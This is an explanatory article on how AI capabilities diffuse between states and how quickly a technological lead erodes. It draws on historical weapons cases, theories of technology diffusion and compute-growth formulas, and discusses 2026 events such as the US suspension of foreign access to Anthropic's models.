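# How AI capabilities spread between states and how quickly a technological lead erodes

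## What it means for AI capabilities to spread between states

AI capabilities spread between states when something that an AI system can do in one country, such as writing a working program or finding security flaws in software, becomes possible in another. This is usually called diffusion. The term covers events as different as a ministry paying to use a foreign model, a university downloading one, and a company hiring engineers from a rival abroad and training its own. The most capable models that exist at a given date make up the frontier, and a state whose companies hold them has a lead. Companies build and use models before they release them, so outsiders can usually measure only the public frontier, meaning the best models they can try.

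*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes capabilities, which are a model's practical abilities, from performance, which researchers can measure directly, for instance as a model's error in predicting the next word of a text. Performance improves fairly smoothly as developers spend more, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Governments care about capabilities, but comparisons between countries mostly rest on test scores, which can reflect either performance or capabilities.

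### What a state needs

A state needs compute, models, talent and know-how to produce frontier AI. Compute means either the chips and data centres that do the calculation or the amount of calculation. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that applies them to a user's request. Talent means the people who can design and manage the training of such a model. Know-how is what those people have learned by doing it, such as which methods work or fail at large scale and how to keep thousands of chips busy on one job.

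Pilz and colleagues base their analysis on compute, but they warn that having a lot of it does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at large scale is a difficult engineering problem. Know-how is easily confused with talent, but a gifted new graduate has little of it, and a detailed technical paper can convey it. Such papers have become rarer. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that gains in efficiency were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

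*Sovereign AI* (2025) divides the matter differently, into data, compute, models and norms. That list suits a government deciding what it wants to control, but it omits people, which makes it too incomplete for tracing how an ability gets from one country to another.

A country with a modest stock of suitable chips may be able to run a model that it could never have trained. Training creates the model's weights. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, and software gradually adjusts the weights until the answers improve. The developer pays for this before the model has any users, and the cost is large (reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4). Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to answer requests without changing them. Each answer costs little, and the total cost depends on how many people use the model.

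Some downloadable models need more than modest hardware, though. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, pointed out that the model is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop. It needs specialised data-centre chips, almost all of which are made by American firms.

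### Access, a working copy and independent production

A state can possess an AI capability in three ways, and much of the disagreement about how fast leads disappear comes from people having different ones in mind.

The weakest form of spread is access to someone else's model. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through an interface its developer controls. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines, can monitor what users ask, and can refuse to serve them.

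A state has more secure access to a model when it holds a working copy. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and thieves who steal a closed model's weights are in much the same position. The developer cannot take the copy back, which is why Pilz and colleagues describe the release of parameters as irreversible. The holder can also adapt the model to local needs, as Singapore's national programme does with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Relying on a copy is expensive, however. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that domestic infrastructure for running open-weight or licensed models on government work costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The copy also becomes outdated, and having this year's weights does not assure a state of getting next year's.

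A state has independent production when it can train the next model itself, which requires all four ingredients. It can then keep improving its models even if it loses a foreign supplier.

Britain shows that a state can have access to advanced AI models without producing them. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, had early and close contact with the strongest American systems. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which the American company Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, showed a significant improvement on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Before Fable 5, a version of the later Mythos 5 for general use, was released in June, the institute helped test its safeguards.

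On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 that afternoon and that the company would disable the models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but Washington reportedly answered that there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Canada's government also lost access to Mythos, which it had gained less than two weeks before (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*).

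The cut-off lasted just under three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) dated its end to 30 June, although researchers at Oxford later described the lifting as partial. American customers had lost the models too, so British firms were no worse supplied than American ones during those weeks. But only the US government could end the suspension; the British government had to ask. Britain's dependence continued after the order ended. In September, Anthropic reportedly declined to give the British institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, while similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

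Britain had no model of its own at that level to fall back on and had not been trying very hard to get one. The junior technology minister had said in February, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that American companies provided most frontier capabilities and that the government's approach was to make sure Britain could use the world's best models (Narayan, 2026).

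A state with a working copy of a model may still depend on others for the machines to run it. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control over around 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and operate it through management software, and they or their governments could make servers on British soil unusable. The 0.1% figure depends heavily on what counts as control, and the researchers gave it while urging Parliament to put critical computing under national control. That much capacity is probably still enough to run a large open-weight model for a few ministries, but far too little to compete at the frontier, which the same researchers think no middle power is likely to reach alone.

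### Time lag and capability gap

People measure how far a follower is behind the leader in two ways. The time lag is how many months after the leader the follower reaches the same level. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two on the same day, in the units of whichever test is used.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures both the lag in time and the gap in capability, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed American model, had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the best publicly released closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a gap of 31 points. Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for that date, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Both lags are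 correct, but the 64 days are the time the follower took to catch up to Claude Fable 5.1's level, while the 93 days are the time since Claude Fable 5.1 reached it. The second figure grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Anyone comparing published lags has to check which measure each one uses.

What connects lag and gap is the leader's speed. Roughly,

capability gap ≈ time lag × the leader's rate of improvement during that time.

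If, hypothetically, the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower trails by 8 months, the gap is 16 points. If the leader then speeds up to 5 points a month while the follower closes to 4 months behind, the gap is 20 points. The lag has halved but the gap has grown by a quarter, so one commentator could report that the follower is catching up and another that it is falling further behind. A long lag can also correspond to a small gap. A follower a year behind a leader that gains only half a point a month is 6 points short.

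Which measure matters depends on what one is worried about. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's protection against a dangerous capability depends on the time between its discovery at a leading company and its arrival in irresponsible hands. Lag matters here because defenders who get a tool for finding software flaws some months before attackers do can use that time to repair the flaws. In a direct contest, the capability gap at that moment matters more, though how much it matters varies by application. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a country with a slightly worse digit reader loses nothing. In automated trading, the side with a marginal advantage can take most of the profit.

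The same paper helps explain how a capability can spread widely while the leader stays in front. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper and methods more efficient. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, since it lets poorer developers reach a fixed level of performance. The same improvements also let a rich developer achieve more with the money it was already spending, which they call the performance effect. So by the time a capability becomes common, the leader has a better one. This argument assumes that all developers share in the improvements and that performance can still rise. When a task has a ceiling, as digit reading does, followers catch up.

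### Diffusion and adoption

Diffusion brings a capability within a state's reach, while adoption means putting it to regular use in an economy, a government or an armed force. Adoption can be slow even in the country that developed the technology. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that in June 2026, before the export order, technology officials in US federal agencies complained that they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos, an American model, and use it on their networks.

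A determined user with fewer resources can move faster. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a late-2025 operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of the work of attacking about thirty targets. By Anthropic's account, the hackers used a commercially available model and wrapped it in their own software. They did not have the model's weights or the ability to train such a model. RUSI argues that tools and operators' skill matter a great deal alongside the model itself. One case from a company's own investigation cannot show how often this happens, but it rules out the idea that the state with the better model always gets more done with AI.

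### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models are American and closed, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the index Raschka uses. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. The leading American open-weight model, released by Amazon on 1 December, scores 323, some way below it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but this is only a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China because it compares ways of releasing models, not countries. Most states build neither kind of model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only two jurisdictions where companies develop frontier models. It treats France, home of Mistral, and Canada, home of Cohere, as boundary cases because both firms train general-purpose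 models with less compute than its frontier threshold. *Sovereign by necessity?* considers frontier-scale production neither feasible nor necessary for most countries.

The length of a lead in months means little unless it is clear whether the lead is in using a model, having a downloadable one, or being able to train one. Canadian customers could use Fable 5 within days of its release in June, until the American order cut off their access. A downloadable model with at least an equal score existed by 4 November, just under five months after the release. No Canadian company yet trains models at the frontier, so the lead over Canada in production continues.

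How a state loses its lead also matters. A follower can buy access, download an open release, steal weights, train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), hire people with the expertise, obtain or make the chips, or rediscover the methods independently. It can also use several of these routes at once. For example, the White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly taken from American models. Governments can close some routes far more easily than others. A single letter stopped foreign access to Fable 5 in an evening, but governments can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

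## Historical studies: how long earlier technological leads lasted

States have usually lost technological leads when rivals stole or bought the technology, hired experts, or made the discovery independently. For the best-known weapons of the twentieth century, the dates are known well enough to measure how long this took. Rivals needed between nine months and several decades, depending heavily on what counts as catching up.

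### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. During the monopoly, some Americans wanted to exploit it by waging preventive war.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bombs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, and the first Soviet device followed it closely. Historians commonly estimate that this saved a year or two. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, which was scarce at first, build a production reactor, which started up only in June 1948, and extract plutonium from the irradiated fuel. This industrial work took most of the four years between the first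 American and Soviet tests.

The first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly after four years, but the Soviet stockpile remained smaller for almost thirty more. By common estimates, the United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and the Soviet Union about five, and the Soviet stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s.

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, lasting either nine months or three years depending on which Soviet bomb counts as the first. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a two-stage device, in which an atomic bomb sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel. It was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry and that drew part of its energy from fusion, but it had a simpler design and about a twenty-fifth of the power. The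 Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955.

Soviet spies also had less to steal for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb. British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, a year before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the two-stage design. Soviet physicists seem to have found the idea largely on their own, although historians still argue about whether hints from abroad helped. China later moved faster than either country. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a two-stage hydrogen bomb 32 months later, a step that had taken the United States more than seven years.

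### HMS Dreadnought

Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns of the largest size, while older battleships carried a mix of sizes, and its turbine engines made it faster. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, credit it with the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, which made every existing fleet obsolete, including Britain's.

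Germany was poorly prepared to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and by 1906 its yards had little more than a decade's experience of building modern ones. Its admirals had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but the yards kept designing obsolete ships until late 1905 because Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the navy, feared that costlier ships would break up the political coalition that funded the fleet.

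Even so, Gilli and Gilli conclude that Germany matched the new ships within three to five years. The first German dreadnoughts entered service in late 1909, still with older piston engines. Tirpitz persuaded a British company to open a turbine plant in Germany, and by 1910–11 German firms with no foreign partner were also making modern turbines, some of them better than the British ones. Germany had little need to copy British armour, since 6-inch plate from the German steelmaker Krupp stopped shells about as well as 8-inch British plate. The German navy bought a British rangefinder for aiming guns, tested its own instrument against it and found that the two performed similarly. Gilli and Gilli report that 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

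Germany did not match the size of the British fleet, mainly because its government cut naval budgets as a land war with France and Russia came closer. At Jutland, Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 16. Britain lost its technical lead within five years but kept its numerical lead through the war.

### Aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in September 1918. The ship itself was easy to imitate, and from 1921 a British mission taught Japanese naval airmen to fly from ships. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes how the Royal Navy, the best in the world at fighting with battleships, valued carriers mainly because their aircraft could spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They treated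 the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own, which was how carriers mattered in the Second World War.

Even after everyone understood this, most navies could not operate carriers well, because launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet takes years of practice. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, Horowitz writes, and in 2018 China was only becoming competent after twenty years of work. China had bought an unfinished Soviet carrier from Ukraine, along with a Russian-designed naval fighter to copy. Its copy, the J-15, could take off from the carrier's ramp with half its fuel or with only four missiles, according to Gilli and Gilli.

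In November 2025 China commissioned a more advanced carrier, the Fujian, which launches aircraft with an electromagnetic catapult. Only the newest American carrier had done this before. Yet more than a century after Argus, only the American, French and Chinese navies use catapults of any kind.

### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz offers an explanation for why some innovations spread in a few years and others hardly spread at all. He argues that two things predict who adopts a new way of fighting. The first is financial cost, which depends on the price of each unit and whether commercial firms already make the underlying technology. The second is how much the organisation must change. A force may have to rethink its main task, recruit and promote different people, and take status away from the officers who currently run it. Adoption capacity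 is the money and organisational flexibility a state needs to adopt the innovation.

When an innovation is expensive but doesn't require deep reorganisation, rich states adopt it and poorer ones look for substitutes, such as an alliance with a state that has it. The balance of power shifts most when an innovation does require deep reorganisation. Even rich states may then fail to adopt it, and the strongest military power is often the one at risk, since its senior officers rose by mastering the old methods.

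This fits Horowitz's cases fairly well. Nuclear weapons were very expensive, but an air force that already had bombers could drop them without fundamentally reorganizing. The German navy of 1906 was likewise already built around battleships. Carriers were expensive and also required admirals to give up the battleship as the centre of the fleet. The remaining case is suicide terrorism, which costs almost nothing but requires a group to change how it recruits and operates.

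The theory's weak point is how it measures organisational rigidity. To test it on terrorist groups, Horowitz used a group's age as the measure of its rigidity. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli objected that this did not fit the management research he had drawn on and that size would be a better measure. It is also hard to tell whether an organisation is flexible until it has tried to adopt something. Horowitz admits that explanations based on military culture risk being circular for this reason, and his own theory runs the same risk wherever the evidence of rigidity is the failure to adopt.

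### Whether complexity has made copying harder

Gilli and Gilli disagree with Horowitz on a more basic point, his claim that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. They think this was true of battleships but is false of modern weapons. They argue that a follower gains from imitation only if it can cheaply acquire the factories, laboratories and skills needed to use foreign designs, and only if the innovator's know-how spreads. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

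A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 of 2006 ran on 1.7 million. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screw heads that protrude less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. With systems this complex and precise, much of what engineers know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by trial and error and could not fully write it down.

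Stolen documents may be of little use to a state that lacks the equipment or expertise to apply them. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The United States has had similar trouble reproducing its own past work. When it needed more of a warhead material codenamed Fogbank, few records survived and most of the experts had left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

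Gilli and Gilli use China's J-20 stealth fighter to test the argument that copying has become easier. If the argument is right, the J-20 should have been an easy case. Chinese hackers had taken some fifty terabytes of data that included designs of American stealth fighters, China had obtained an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, and it spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. Yet when the J-20 entered service in 2017, its engines were underpowered and radar could detect its sides and rear too easily. It was not especially cheap either, at an estimated $100–120 million against $143 million for the F-22. Gilli and Gilli call this a saving of 14 to 20%, although their figures work out at 16 to 30%.

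The comparison of three to five years for the battleship with more than twenty for the fighter uses different starting points. The battleship figure is counted from Britain's launch of its ship, and the fighter figure from the start of China's programme. The United States also took about twenty years to develop the F-22. Counting from the F-22's entry into service in 2005 to the J-20's in 2017 gives a lag of twelve years, or more if the J-20 was still the worse aircraft. That is at least twice Germany's lag in battleships, so the conclusion still holds in a weaker form.

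The choice of cases is a harder problem. Horowitz calls stealth an outlier, uniquely difficult to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few hundred years. A comparison that ends with stealth will show copying getting harder even if other technologies did not become harder to copy. The security scholar Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), also questions the choice of the Dreadnought as the earlier case. He argues that it was unusually easy to copy because it mostly recombined existing technology and the Japanese and Americans had thought of it first. He suggests precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel. Farley also points out that governments would not need export controls if complexity alone protected their weapons. Those controls may explain some of China's delay, though he largely accepts the Gillis' conclusion.

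Adoption-capacity theory suggests that China could acquire an aircraft like the J-20, because it had the money and an air force that already flew fighters. China did acquire it, but the theory does little to explain why the engines gave so much trouble. The Gillis' account explains that better. It is worse on carriers, because the navy that invented the carrier had all the know-how and still misjudged its use.

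The evidence in the article stops in early 2019. China has since put its own engines in the J-20 and, by most outside estimates, has built more J-20s than the roughly 190 F-22s that America made. Complexity seems to have delayed China without stopping it, which is consistent with the Gillis' argument, since they did not predict that China would fail. Their supporting assumption that AI could only complement the intuition of experienced designers now looks weaker. If AI systems can now supply some of that judgement, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than it was in 2019.

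### How long technologies take to reach the rest of the world

Weapons are a small and unusual sample of technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 mostly civilian technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records of the first use in each country are rare, so the two economists inferred the date from the shape of the usage curve. In simplified form,

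y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the logarithm of the amount in use (tonnage of steamships, for example), t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after adoption and then flattens. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. The constant a captures how heavily the country uses the technology, so that light use does not look like a late start. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, according to an earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), which put the average lag at 47 years and the median at 35.

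These lags are measured from a technology's invention, so even the leading country has one, and they don't show how far one great power was ahead of another. For steam and motor ships, the lag is counted from an American patent of 1788, and the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan therefore adopted them 113 years after the patent but only 88 years after the United States. Most of the countries in the average were also too poor to rival a great power. Japan later became one of the fastest adopters, and its lag for twentieth-century technologies was similar to that of the United States.

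Lags have shortened a great deal. In the 2008 version, a technology invented ten years later reached the average country 4.3 years sooner, and the trend was nearly as steep before 1950 as after it, so neither computers nor post-war globalisation began it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Some of their estimates:

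| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of the decline in lags arises because newer technologies have been observed for less time. The 4G data end in 2023, so they cannot include a lag of more than fourteen years, and countries that have not yet adopted a technology have no lag to count. Solar power shows that recent inventions can also spread slowly, especially when they need a lot of physical equipment.

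Countries can also adopt a technology and still use it much less than others do. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues put developing countries' intensity of use at about half that of advanced economies. Their figure for 4G is 135% of the advanced-economy level, but it measures how many people live within reach of a network, not how much they use it.

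Slow adoption affects national power because it lowers income. In Comin and Hobijn's model, each extra year of lag across all technologies lowers a country's income per head by about 2%, and differences in when countries adopt technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between them.

### Ding's case for spreading over inventing

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that states rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies faster than their rivals, wherever those technologies were invented. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have so many uses that they eventually change most industries. Ding argues that spreading them quickly depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. His theory differs from an older one, which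 holds that a state rises by dominating the new leading industries of its time.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's three main cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, machinery spread quickly in Britain because it had many mechanical and civil engineers, whose associations connected them to scientists and entrepreneurs. In the Second Industrial Revolution, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries and overtook Britain. The third case is Japan, whose firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. Under the older theory, Japan should have gone on to overtake the United States, but it did not. Ding attributes this to computers spreading faster and more widely through the American economy.

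Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the rival theories predict different outcomes for it. But Japan had about half America's population, so it would have needed about twice the output per person to match the size of the American economy. Its failure to do so may therefore have had little to do with the skills of its software engineers. David Kang, another of the reviewers, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States and that China is likely to.

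Daniel Drezner accepts much of the history but doubts that anyone can use it, because nobody has a reliable way to identify a general-purpose technology in advance. He adds that the gains arrive decades after the invention, so a shift in power would be under way long before a government had reason to act. He also argues that the theory leaves out politics, although the spread of a technology creates losers who will resist it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the related criticism that Ding identifies good institutions by their results. They also ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could obstruct a country's own efforts. The American order that cut off Fable 5 abroad in June 2026 showed that it could, at least for three weeks.

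Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China in AI because its computer scientists and AI specialists are more likely to work throughout the economy. He also discusses this rivalry in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). If he is right, a rival that matches the best American model within months has gained less than it seems, since most of the advantage comes from years of use. But his theory is about economic power, and a state that loses this long contest could still do serious damage with a capability it has just copied.

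### What Horowitz expected of AI

Horowitz applied adoption-capacity theory to AI in his 2018 article, when the most impressive systems could each do only one thing, such as playing Go. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine and thought its spread would depend largely on where the militarily useful versions came from.

In Horowitz's first scenario, military AI capabilities come from commerce. Companies everywhere have reasons to develop or imitate profitable software, and they publish tools and research that governments can use. Leads are then short, and competition resembles that of the late nineteenth century, when Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States all contended in steel and chemicals. Armies with equally good software might compete by fielding more machines or by planning better how to use them. Horowitz gives the example of France in 1940, where both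 sides had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had worked out how to combine them.

In the second scenario, the important systems are military from the start. Software that coordinates a battle at machine speed has no close civilian equivalent. Image recognition does, but it needs hardening against jamming and deception before an army can rely on it. Rivals would have to steal such systems, as the Soviets did with the bomb, or work them out from what they could observe. Leads would last longer, and the existing great powers would benefit if they could reorganise themselves. He doubted that even general AI would give one country a lead large enough to secure its position before others caught up.

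In 2026, the same commercial model can write business software and find security flaws that an attacker could use, so a good deal of military value now spreads at commercial speed, as in the first scenario. But Horowitz also thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might become leaders or fast followers, and none of those countries has a company at the frontier. He had said this would not happen if the hardware for training stayed too expensive for firms in most countries, in which case AI would spread through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage.

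The older cases also fit AI least well where they involve hardware. A stolen battleship plan still left Germany with years of construction, and fifty terabytes of data about stealth fighters did not give China an engine. A copied set of model weights works as well as the original as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips, because the weights already contain the results of the developer's trial and error. But the histories of plutonium, jet engines and carrier decks are much closer guides to training the next model.

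Historical lags also need adjusting for the faster pace of AI development. A German battleship that came five years after Dreadnought was still worth having in 1916, whereas a five-year-old AI model would be of little use against a current one.

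## Models of how a lead in AI shrinks or grows

How long a lead in AI lasts depends on how fast the technology improves and how unequal the rivals' resources are. The simplest published model of this comes from Pilz and colleagues, who adapted it from earlier work on data. Money buys compute, at a rate set by the price of chips, and compute produces performance, at a rate set by the efficiency of the training methods. If i is what a developer spends, b the compute it gets and p the performance of the model it trains, then

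b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), and so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

AI chips and algorithms both improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If both trends hold at once, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

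### Three developers and one capability

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three developers with fixed budgets. A large company spends heavily to advance the frontier, a second company trains models on a moderate budget, and an individual has very little money. Any model above a certain level of performance has an ability they call Capability X.

Consider a large company, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual, none of whom can at first afford an AI model with capability level X. Efficiency gains lower the cost of reaching X, which is called the access effect. The large company can afford X after one round of gains, the moderate spender after a second, and the individual after a third. The same gains also improve the performance each can get for a fixed budget, which is called the performance effect. By the time the individual reaches X, both companies are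 therefore well past it, and the large one may have found further abilities that nobody else has. All three eventually reach X, but their ranking stays the same throughout.

The example assumes constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and developers who can use only the models they train themselves. All three assumptions are false. Investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the biggest spenders. The richest companies also hire many of the best researchers, keep their discoveries to themselves and in some cases design their own chips. These advantages lengthen a lead, but a follower can shorten it by renting, downloading or stealing the leader's model instead of waiting until it can afford to train one.

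The curves in the article are sketches, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about their slopes. The model therefore shows the direction of each change but not how long it takes.

### A formula for the time lag

Estimating a lead's duration also requires the concept of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A developer with twice as many chips as a rival and methods three times as efficient has six times the rival's effective compute.

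Suppose the leader's effective compute is E today and grows by a factor G each year. The follower has k times less compute, uses equally good methods and grows at the same rate. After t years the follower has E·Gᵗ/k. It reaches the leader's present level when that equals E, so

Gᵗ = k, and therefore t = ln k / ln G.

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, G is 12. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a k of 10, so its lag is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) cuts the compute the follower needs by two-thirds, k falls to about 3.3 and the lag to about 6 months.

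Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 22 months behind, only twice as far behind as one with a tenth.

Unlike the lag, the capability gap doesn't depend on G. If a model gains s points on some test for every tenfold increase in effective compute, the follower is always s·log₁₀k points behind. Faster progress shortens the lag but leaves this gap unchanged, because the leader gains more points in each month of the shorter lag. To close the gap, the follower has to reduce k.

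### How fast effective compute is growing

Compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026). Estimates of the yearly improvement in methods vary far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about threefold, but bases this on the falling cost of running models rather than training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, with a wide range. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

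The formula turns these into the following lags:

| Compute growth per year | Improvement in methods per year | G | Lag if k = 10 (months) | Lag if k = 3.3 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 7 | 4 |
| 5× | 50× | 250 | 5 | 3 |

Open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, which matches a handicap of 3.3 and tenfold gains in methods. This match is weak support, since other pairs of numbers would fit equally well. The last column also involves some double counting. Ho thinks much of the measured progress in methods comes from better training data, including the outputs of stronger models. A high figure for methods may therefore already include the help that cut k to 3.3.

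The estimates are so imprecise because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. In an example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month to a year would give the false result that the training compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, each year.

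A follower may also care less about progress at the frontier than about how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach each level of ability. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current level in about nine months, even without buying more chips. At threefold, it would take just over two years.

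One reader objected that the method seemed unreliable because individual results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, and far higher with Grok 4 included. The reader also objected that models such as Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their capabilities. Dropping Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the average to 44-fold but did not change the median. The reader still thought the method overstated the pace, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

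G may not stay this high. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Unless developers compensated with more chips, compute growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. With methods improving threefold a year, the follower with a tenth of the leader's resources would lag by nearly 12 months instead of 10. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore lengthen followers' lag in months without making them any worse relative to the leader.

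### Secret methods and a growing deficit

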